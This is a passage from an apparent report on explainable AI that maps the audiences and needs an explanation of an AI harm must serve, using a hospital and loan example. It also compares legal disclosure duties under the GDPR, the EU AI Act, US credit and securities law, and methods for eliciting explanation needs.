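The best-known grouping of audiences by expertise comes from Mohseni and colleagues, and *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) still uses it. *AI novices* use AI products in daily life but know little about how they work. *Data experts* use machine learning for analysis, research or decisions. *AI experts* design the models. In the original scheme, a person's group determines their needs, so experts get tools for finding faults, while novices get transparency and reasons to trust the system.

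Expertise affects how an explainer should write. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 79 studies, concluded that experts tend to demand more detail, while other people may prefer something short and clear. But a single scale of expertise hides large differences. For example, Mangold and colleagues count a doctor with no experience of machine learning as an AI novice, which puts her in the same group as her patients.

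*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis separately. It suggests that many studies may contradict one another because their participants knew different things. It also notes that most studies measure knowledge by asking people to rate their own.

### What people know

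*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticizes both kinds of list for inferring people's needs from the group they belong to. (Its framework is separate from the seven sources of harm that Harini Suresh devised with Guttag.) An auditor with little technical training may want to examine individual cases just as closely as a developer does. Doctors and patients may both be "consumers" of a diagnosis, yet need different explanations of it. Someone's needs can also change as they become familiar with the system, even if their role stays the same.

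The framework therefore describes knowledge and needs independently. It divides knowledge into three kinds. *Formal* knowledge consists of theories that people learn through long study, often from textbooks. *Instrumental* knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn by demonstration and practice. *Personal* knowledge comes from a person's own life and includes memories, values and tricks of the trade.

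People can have each of the three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, which makes a grid of nine cells. The contexts are machine learning itself; the *data domain*, or the subject the data are about, such as medicine or lending; and the *milieu*, or the surroundings, from the room where someone uses the system to the society outside.

Suppose the hospital system that used cost as a measure of need leaves a Black woman with diabetes and heart disease out of the extra-care programme. The grid below gives invented examples of what she, her physician and an advocate from a local health group might know.

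| Context and kind of knowledge | Patient | Physician | Community advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, formal | None | A statistics course at medical school | Has read about how models learn from labels |
| Machine learning, instrumental | None | None | Has tried a free tool for testing models |
| Machine learning, personal | None | None | Remembers which questions other developers avoided |
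| Medicine, formal | What she has read about her illnesses | Medical training | Some public health |
| Medicine, instrumental | Uses a glucose meter | Uses patient records and older risk calculators | Works with hospital statistics |
| Medicine, personal | Her symptoms, and the appointments she couldn't get to | Similar patients who got worse | What dozens of local patients have told the group |
| Surroundings, formal | None | A lecture on unequal access to care | The history of hospital closures in the district |
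| Surroundings, instrumental | Uses a phone assistant | Uses a phone assistant | Has dealt with automated checks on benefit claims |
| Surroundings, personal | What a day off work costs her | How little time a clinic visit allows | Whom local people trust |

The patient would rank lowest in AI expertise, but she knows that her medical bills were low because she couldn't get to the clinic. This fact shows that the label is faulty, and the developers may not know it. The investigator should therefore learn from her as well as give her an explanation. The physician knows no more than she does about building models, but could follow an explanation that compared the new system with the older risk calculators.

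The grid describes individuals, so another patient's column could look quite different. She might be a statistician, for example.

### What people want to do

The other half of the framework has three levels. The top level consists of two long-term *goals*, understanding the model and building trust in it. Suresh and colleagues do not expect any single explanation to achieve either. They also note that someone who understands a model better may trust it less, which would often be the right response after a harm.

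Below the goals are seven *objectives*, which people want to achieve in the shorter term. The table applies each to the hospital example. Suresh and colleagues tried out their framework on 58 papers, and the last column shows how many of them mentioned each objective.

| Objective | Who might have it after the harm | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | The developer, who has to replace the label, and the patient, who can say why her costs were low | 21 |
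| Ensure compliance with standards or regulations | A regulator, or the hospital's own auditors | 17 |
| Work out how to use the output in further actions | The physician, who has to decide how much weight to give a low score | 13 |
| Justify or explain an action the output influenced | The physician, who has to tell the patient why the programme left her out | 21 |
| Understand how one's data is being used | The patient, who wants to know whether the hospital used her bills | 6 |
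| Learn about the subject | A health researcher who studies which patients go without care | 10 |
| Contest a decision | The patient, who wants a place, and the advocate, who wants a review of everyone the system left out | 7 |

At the bottom are five *tasks*, the immediate steps people take towards an objective. One task can serve several objectives.

| Task | Objectives it can serve | Papers (of 58) |
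|---|---|---|
| Judge how reliable one prediction is | Using the output, contesting | 5 |
| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Debugging, compliance, using the output, contesting | 8 |
| Find out what information the model uses | Justifying, understanding data use | 6 |
| Find out how different factors affect the output | Compliance, learning about the subject | 11 |
| Understand the model's strengths and limits | Debugging, using the output | 5 |

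The physician, patient and advocate might all want to detect a mistake, but they would do it differently. The physician could compare the patient's score with her medical record. The patient could check whether the hospital's information about her is correct. The advocate would need results for whole groups of patients.

The tasks do not include techniques such as counterfactual explanation, which are ways of carrying out a task. Leaving them out helps prevent the common mistake of choosing a technique before finding out what anyone wants to do with it. *Recourse*, for example, means changing something about oneself to get a better decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from contesting a decision. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong. Suresh and colleagues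 object that when a mortgage applicant suspects discrimination, telling her how much more she had to earn makes it her job to change.

Contesting a decision can require different amounts of information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes what is enough to trigger a review from what is enough to overturn the decision. If the patient learns that the system predicted costs rather than illness, she may have grounds to ask for a review. To get the decision reversed, she might also have to show that she is as ill as patients who got a place.

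### Whose needs the 58 papers discussed

Suresh and colleagues found the papers through keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys. They left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users or mentioned users only in passing. At least two of them coded each paper for every kind of knowledge and every need it discussed, and they settled disagreements by talking them through. Every category in the framework appeared in more than one paper.

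Debugging and justifying appeared three times as often as contesting, and more than three times as often as understanding how one's data is used. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning came up in 23 papers, formal knowledge of the data domain in 19, and formal knowledge of the wider surroundings, which an ethicist or a student of information policy might have, in only 4.

By 2021, this research had mostly been about people who build models and professionals who act on their outputs. Patients and applicants also appeared, but often as people to whom a professional had to justify a decision. Even the count of seven papers on contesting decisions overstates how much attention this need received. Most of the papers that covered contesting or data use argued for these needs on legal grounds and offered no method of meeting them. One of the seven was about clinicians who disagreed with a diagnostic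 tool, rather than people harmed by a decision.

The sample was not random, so the exact proportions matter less than the pattern. Because the sample excluded papers with no users in mind, it may understate how much of the field was working for developers. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which approached the subject through administrative law, independently remarked that few papers had designed explanations to help people contest decisions.

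### Later counts

Later reviews have mostly counted study participants rather than recording what they wanted to do. The reviews therefore show whom researchers have consulted, but not whether contesting has become as common a goal as debugging.

Ordinary people now seem well represented in user studies, but participants do not necessarily have a decision to contest. Of the 65 user studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, 56 tested systems only on AI novices, though these included some doctors and other professionals. Peixoto and colleagues found 33 studies with general users, 29 with domain experts and 17 with both technical and non-technical people. In Mangold and colleagues' review, consumer and lifestyle products such as fitness and navigation apps were the largest group, and entertainment was as common as healthcare. *Information That Matters* (2024) observed that research had still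 not explored decision subjects in depth.

What researchers asked people to do also matters. According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), lay users were the target of 87 per cent of quantitative studies but only 22 per cent of qualitative ones, which are usually where participants can raise concerns that the researchers hadn't thought of. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) found that, when analysing needs before building anything, researchers involved domain experts in 46.7 per cent of papers and machine learning experts in 33.3 per cent.

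Studies rarely include some groups of people. Only one of the 79 studies in Peixoto and colleagues' review included anyone with a disability (participants who reported a visual impairment). *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies. Of the 107 that reported where participants came from, 87 sampled only people from Western countries. Only 7 of the 206 considered explanations that mention outside factors such as social rules or context. Psychological studies suggest that people in many non-Western cultures prefer to explain human behaviour by such factors, but none of the 206 studies tested whether this preference extends to explanations of AI.

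Many papers involve no users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a test with people in only 128, or 0.7 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because the study looked for such tests only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases. An earlier survey it cites found tests with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Even at that rate, most researchers would be claiming to explain something without testing whether anyone understood it. Researchers appear to prioritise new methods. *Position* (2026) found that 77 per cent of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed one.

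There is better evidence that developers and other professionals use different methods. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting models that process text. Researchers in other fields, such as health and finance, rarely used explanations of a model's internal parts. But these "non-developers" were themselves researchers, so we can infer little from this finding about patients or loan applicants.

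The gap seems to persist for contesting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* says that many authors call contesting an important aim of explanation, but few have spelled out what it requires. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* aims to formalize contesting, as has already been done for recourse.

### Objections to the framework

Suresh and colleagues derived their framework from publications and then tested it on publications, including some they had used to build it, so the papers were likely to fit. Nobody asked harmed people what they want, so the test cannot show that the list includes it.

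Suresh and colleagues partly answer this by looking beyond computer science to law and participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help to study it. This led them to include two goals that earlier surveys had missed, contesting decisions and understanding data use. Some of the papers they used also reported interviews, mostly with professionals. Suresh and colleagues do not consider the framework complete, and they urge designers to involve people whose interests conflict with those of the organisation in charge.

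Workshops with lay people offer some independent support. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants wanted explanations to detect errors such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, to expose discrimination, to learn how to do better next time, and to appeal decisions. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one said. These goals all fit the framework, but it has no objective for finding out who was responsible or for preventing the same thing from happening to someone else. Its objectives mostly concern a model and its output, so an investigator should expect a harmed person to want things that are not on the list.

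Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that personal knowledge is also hard to identify and classify. A patient's experience of her illness belongs to medicine, but her experience of getting to the clinic could belong to medicine or to her surroundings. Experimenters may not notice such knowledge at all. The framework draws on models of expertise that include several finer types, such as tacit and informal knowledge, but Suresh and colleagues put them all under "personal" because they found too little evidence in the literature to separate them. This makes studies hard to compare. It matters much less after a harm, when an investigator needs to find out that the patient missed appointments and can put the fact in either cell.

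The treatment of persuasion is more debatable. Some of the 58 papers discussed explanations meant to persuade the user. Suresh and colleagues left this aim out because it belongs to the company that deploys the system, while the framework describes what people want for themselves. The rule is sensible, but they don't seem to apply it consistently. They kept trust-building, the most common need (it appeared in 26 papers), even though companies want it too. Calderon and Reichart cite Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" feature, which the company designed partly to build trust. In Hong and colleagues' interviews, builders wanted to win the trust of colleagues and customers.

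An investigator should therefore record what the organisation hopes to gain from an explanation, but keep it separate from the audience's needs. A hospital that wants the patient to drop her complaint has a reason to emphasise her low score and leave out the label, and anyone who reviews the draft should know about that motive.

### Finding the audiences a role list misses

These steps combine the three approaches. They are a suggestion, and nobody has tested them as a procedure.

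1. Start with Tomsett and colleagues' six roles, and write down particular people or groups instead of job titles. If someone might have two roles, enter them under both. That way nobody has to settle whether the doctor or the patient is the executor.
2. Ask who cares for the decision subject, depends on her or speaks for her. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) treats legal representatives as an audience of their own. A harmed person's lawyer may have no means of auditing the system, and may be unable to make sense of the raw results if someone else does.
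3. Find out whose records went into the system and who appears in its outputs. These people may never have used it, like the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake images of them.
4. Go through the seven objectives and ask who else might have each one. Patients can spot errors, and lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision that did not affect them personally.
5. Look for gaps in the knowledge grid. If nobody on the list knows how people in the district get to hospital, find someone who does.
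6. Ask the people on the list who is missing, and what form of explanation they can use. Many explanations rely on charts, which may be useless to someone who can't see them. In preliminary work by Peixoto and colleagues, people who did not rely on sight found simple explanations easier to understand than detailed ones.
7. Combine people who know similar things and want to do the same thing, and split any group whose members don't. The patient and her daughter may be able to share a letter. Two patients with the same illness may need different ones if one wants a place in the programme and the other wants the hospital to stop using her bills.

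## What laws and standard disclosures require

Some audiences have a legal right to information about a harm, but no general law requires an organisation to explain every harm to everyone affected. Data protection law gives rights to people assessed by a machine, US credit law gives rights to applicants refused credit, the EU's AI Act provides for reports to regulators, and securities law protects investors. A lender may therefore have to explain the same model several times, with different facts each time.

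### The Austrian phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

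A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information that contradicted the assessment by showing very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency gave her no more information, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling.

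CK went to another court. Its expert said CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, although such statements can mislead when several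 factors interact. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it reported to CK, it had to explain how it reached the real one.

The Court reasoned that people need an explanation of the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise their GDPR rights to contest it, give their own view and have a human intervene.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked may see. The ruling therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

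This right might still not cover the refused loan applicant, because it applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing and a loan officer handled hers. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The applicant has a good argument that the human step was a formality if the officer looked only at the recommendation, but the applicant may have no right to this explanation if the officer weighed her whole file.

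The GDPR right is in force. On 1 July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate package that would amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process.

### When a person made the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act would close much of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article applies even with a human in the loop. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans among the high-risk uses.

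The applicant could ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That explanation should include what the officer did with the score, so an account of the model alone would not be enough. The article does not expressly require the lender to disclose its formula or its results for other applicants. The right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

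It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers.

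The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed date, unless they later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep its current model beyond December 2027 and argue that Article 86 does not apply to it. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other articles by name but not this one. The lender's reading seems stronger, but it is an inference from the dates, not an official position.

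### What an American lender has to write

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them. The same rules apply whether a model, a fixed rule or a loan officer made the decision.

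The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. A letter that says only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score does not comply. For the applicant who rents and has often changed jobs, the letter might list "length of employment" and "housing status". The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender therefore need not disclose its formula, threshold or the weight of each factor.

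If the lender relied on a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency, give any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Neither Act entitles her to have the lender reconsider.

These duties are in force, but official guidance on them has changed. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which guidance only interprets, so a change in guidance does not permit lenders to send vaguer letters. State authorities can also act, as the Massachusetts attorney general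 did over Earnest Operations' allegedly inaccurate and non-specific notices.

### What a regulator must be told

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. A lender that builds its own model is the provider as well as the user. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the four kinds of serious incident:

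- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach that affects people in several countries.

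In the draft guidance's example of indirect causation, a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. But one such refusal would probably not be reportable, because the Commission limits the fundamental-rights category to significant interference "on a large scale", such as a scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The applicant's complaint might start an investigation that ends in a report, but the report would be about renters as a group.

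The same reasoning applies to Maria's arrest. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable breach is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds, but a single false match might not qualify. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, incidents in financial services also require an extra report only if they involve fundamental rights.

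The draft also leaves out incidents caused by users' unexpected errors or unforeseeable misuse. This could exclude some of the harms that Suresh and Guttag trace to deployment, and a regulator that relied only on these reports would then undercount those harms.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the draft reporting form.

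| Part of the form | Fields | Do they concern causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Authority and reference number; dates of the report, the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness; type of report; kind of incident; contact details; reports under other laws | No |
| AI system | EU database number; name, description and intended purpose; model, serial, batch and version numbers | Indirectly, because a version number can point to a recent change |
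| Incident | What went wrong, its effects and the likely causality; number of users affected; who operated the system; remedial actions; who first reported it | Yes: what went wrong and the likely causality |
| Provider's analysis | Preliminary findings; first corrective actions; planned investigations; root causes and conclusion; reasons if the incident proves not reportable; review of the risk assessment | Yes: preliminary findings and root causes |
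| General comments | Free text | Only if the provider chooses |

The form's fields on causes are open text, so a provider could write only "model error". The form has no separate field for the label, the threshold or the person who approved them. It also counts "users affected", although the people harmed are often not users. If 12 loan officers used a model to refuse thousands of renters, a provider who read the field literally would report 12 users affected. The form also doesn't record what the provider has told the people harmed.

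The duty to investigate may be more valuable than the form. The provider must investigate the incident without delay, and must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authority. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. If providers comply, investigators will less often find that the decisive record is missing.

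The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It is voluntary and meant to make reports from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria fall into eight groups:

- incident metadata, such as the date and a description
- details of the harm
- the people and the environment affected
- the economic context
- data and input
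- the AI model
- the task and output
- other information

The groups on data, model and task come closest to identifying the causes, because they describe the parts of the system where a fault may lie. But a description of the training data does not show that the data caused the harm, so an investigator still has to establish whether it did.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. Its status is now uncertain, like that of Article 86, because both depend on the postponed classification of high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July amendments, the Commission had not yet published the final guidance, and several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI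 systems.

### What investors must be told

Reports under Article 73 go to authorities, not the public. In the United States, publicly traded companies must describe their *material* risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings. They have to disclose a harm to others only if it threatens the company's finances.

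Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how often companies disclose the risks behind real incidents in these filings. They collected 9,001 incidents recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They had language models label the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risks by the 24 risk types in the MIT repository. The researchers then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

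For half of these incidents (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed it both before and after for 845 incidents, only after for 99 and only before for 7. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

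Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67 per cent of *system failures*, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They did so for only 2 per cent of *social system harms*, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Disclosure has improved for system failures but has hardly changed for social system harms.

| Kind of harm | Share never disclosed, earlier | Share never disclosed, since 2024 |
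|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Representational harms | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies that list many risks would produce this pattern by chance. They shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms. The actual figures were 62 per cent and 1 per cent.

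The study's preferred explanation is that companies mention a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can sue or complain, but damage to public debate seldom gives any individual a claim. The explanation is plausible, but the study recorded disclosures, not costs, and some companies may have left serious costs out of their filings.

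Even when companies disclose a risk, readers learn little about the actual harm. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations, the company named only itself as a victim. For 845 incidents, companies had disclosed the risk type all along. After these incidents, they left 378 of the disclosure passages unchanged and revised another 368 without adding anything about that risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

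The matching was generous because a general warning about AI errors counted as disclosure of every incident of that type, so the true coverage is probably lower than half. Even if a warning about any AI harm had counted, 26 per cent of incidents would still have gone undisclosed. The labels appear reliable, since agreement between the main model and a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

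The study is less informative about lenders, because five technology and car companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents and the databases depend on news coverage. Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58 per cent of incidents when they had supplied the system, but for only 24 per cent when they had merely used it. The lower figure may be relevant to a bank that buys a scoring model, since the bank uses the system but didn't supply it.

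Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that either companies should also disclose serious effects on other people, a standard known as *double materiality*, or public authorities should impose penalties large enough for investors to care about. The objections to the first proposal are that securities law exists to protect investors and that a broader duty might mostly produce boilerplate, much as happened with cybersecurity. According to research the paper cites, companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely associated with later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led firms to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it. The case for penalties looks stronger. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after a $650 million privacy settlement, and the other improvements the paper mentions also followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not the filings.

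### What developers document by custom

Someone tracing a harm may also find a *model card*, a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. On model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, these cards are customary but have no standard content. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because developers had not filled in the template. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with text of their own.

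Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the risks from these cards and compared them with the MIT repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, which account for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for fewer than 15 per cent of incidents. Both groups paid little attention to malicious use and misinformation, although these accounted for the largest share of incidents. The categories overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100 per cent.

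The language model's labels are approximate. They matched human coders' labels for 84 per cent of a sample of 50 risks. Many cards also describe hobbyists' models that may never have affected anyone. Still, an investigator shouldn't treat a risk's absence from a model card as evidence that the developer considered the risk and ruled it out.

### One refused loan under each law

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and the United States, is listed on a US exchange, and refused the applicant because she rents and often changes jobs.

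| Recipient and source of the duty | What the lender must say | What it can leave out | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU, GDPR | Which of her data it used and the procedure and principles it applied, if the decision was automated | The full formula. An authority or court decides about trade secrets | Yes |
| Applicant in the EU, AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an officer made it | The full formula, results for other people | Formally, but probably unusable until December 2027 |
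| Applicant in the US, credit law | The specific principal reasons, such as length of employment | How each factor counted, the threshold, other applicants | Yes |
| EU regulator, AI Act Article 73 | Nothing about one refusal. If the model excludes a group on a large scale, what went wrong and the root causes | Nothing relevant to the investigation | Formally, with the same doubt |
| US investors, securities law | Nothing, unless the lending practice is a material risk to the company | The applicant, and harms with no material cost | Yes |

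A lender could comply with every row and still leave the applicant's main questions unanswered. None of these laws clearly entitles her to know who decided that renting should count, or whether the lender wrongly refuses other renters more often than owners. The regulator might learn this, but doesn't have to tell her. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, but a private advocacy group working on her behalf has no such power.

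CK also cannot easily check what the lender tells her. The Court of Justice required a true account of the procedure, but it did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, which was the only item that would have let her test the account herself. She has to rely on an authority or court to test it.

### The case for withholding some of it

A lender that spent years developing a model has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying it, but this interest conflicts with a loan applicant's needs less often than companies suggest. The applicant mostly wants reasons she can understand and dispute, and the Court has held that a complex formula is a poor way to give them. The main conflict arises when she wants to prove that the stated reasons are false. Showing the formula to an authority instead of to her is a sensible compromise, provided the authority has staff who can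 test it.

The lender may also fear that applicants will manipulate their scores. Suppose it discloses that owning one's home adds 0.1 to the score. Some applicants might claim a parent's house as their own, which would raise their scores without making them more likely to repay. If enough people did this, the feature would stop predicting repayment, and honest renters could pay for other people's defaults.

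The argument that explanations help people game the system is strongest for fraud detection, where some of the people being assessed are trying to deceive the system and can change their behaviour quickly. It is weak for facts the lender verifies independently, such as missed payments. It is weaker still for errors in the applicant's file, since correcting a false record is not gaming. A lender worried about manipulation can tell the applicant which facts counted against her and where it got them, and disclose the exact points and cut-offs only to the regulator.

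## Asking people what they need explained

A lender can ask the refused applicant what she wants to know beyond what the law requires it to tell her, but her answer will depend partly on how it asks. Engineers call finding out what people need *elicitation*. It can involve watching people or showing them drafts, but the cheapest methods rely on what people say about themselves.

### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

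An interviewer talks to one person at a time and can ask what an answer means. In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among several people, and one person's remark may remind another of something. In a survey, many people answer the same written questions, but nobody can follow up on a puzzling answer.

Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared focus groups, interviews and surveys at a large German IT consulting company whose staff used a web-based personnel system. They held two focus groups of six people and 18 interviews, and collected 188 usable survey responses. Participants answered background questions, used the software for a few minutes, heard a short introduction to explanation needs and then said what they needed explained.

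The researchers also had a list of categories, such as how to operate the system, why it behaves as it does, what its terms mean, and privacy. One focus group and nine interviewees saw this list before they named any needs. Everyone else named needs first, then saw the list and could add more. The researchers counted each need once, however many people raised it, and added up the time participants and moderators spent.

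| Method | People | Distinct needs | Personnel hours | Distinct needs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, before the list | 9 | 96 | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Interviews, total after the list | Same 9 | 133 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Interviews, list shown first | Other 9 | 105 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Survey, before the list | 188 | 327 | 35.4 | 9.2 |
| Survey, total after the list | Same 188 | 364 | 39.0 | 9.3 |
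| Focus group, before the list | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group, total after the list | Same 6 | 27 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Focus group, list shown first | Other 6 | 23 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the number of needs per hour. Obaidi and colleagues print these rates in an hours-and-minutes format, so their "12:42" for interviews means about 12.7 needs per hour, not 12.42.

Interviews produced the most distinct needs per hour, and the survey produced the most overall. The survey probably took more time than the hours counted for it, which cover only the 188 people whose answers the researchers kept and leave out the considerable work of sorting 471 answers. Of the 895 people who started the survey, only 277 finished, and many of the others left after the software questions or the introduction to explainability. The low figures for focus groups come from just two groups, one made up of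 people who knew each other well, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

Counting distinct needs also undervalues repetition. One need came up 17 times in the survey, but by this measure it counts only once. An organisation deciding what to put in every customer's letter wants to know when many people have the same question.

A skilled moderator may matter as much as the choice of method. Habiba and colleagues had practitioners at Daimler Truck try interviews, brainstorming and task analysis. In the brainstorming, participants drifted towards familiar subjects such as performance and safety, and a few people dominated. Those who analysed tasks had trouble deciding where in the work an explanation belonged.

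### When to show the list, and how little the answers overlapped

The nine interviewees who saw the list late named 133 distinct needs, about a quarter more than the nine who saw it first. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that an early list restricts people to its categories, while a late one reminds them of needs they have missed. For example, nobody in the late-list interviews raised privacy and security unprompted, but interviewees named three such needs after seeing the list.

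The second half of this explanation has better evidence than the first. People who saw the list first named 105 needs, more than the 96 the other group named without it, so the early list did not obviously hold them back. The late-list group named more needs overall because it added 37 in a second round. A second round with a different prompt, or just a pause and "anything else?", might have worked too. It still makes sense to ask an open question first, because people who have seen a list can't go back to answering without it.

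The three methods found mostly different needs. Including the late list, 336 needs came only from the survey, 105 only from interviews and 22 only from the focus group. Another 25 came from both the survey and the interviews. The totals imply that 30 of the 493 needs, or 6 per cent, came from more than one method.

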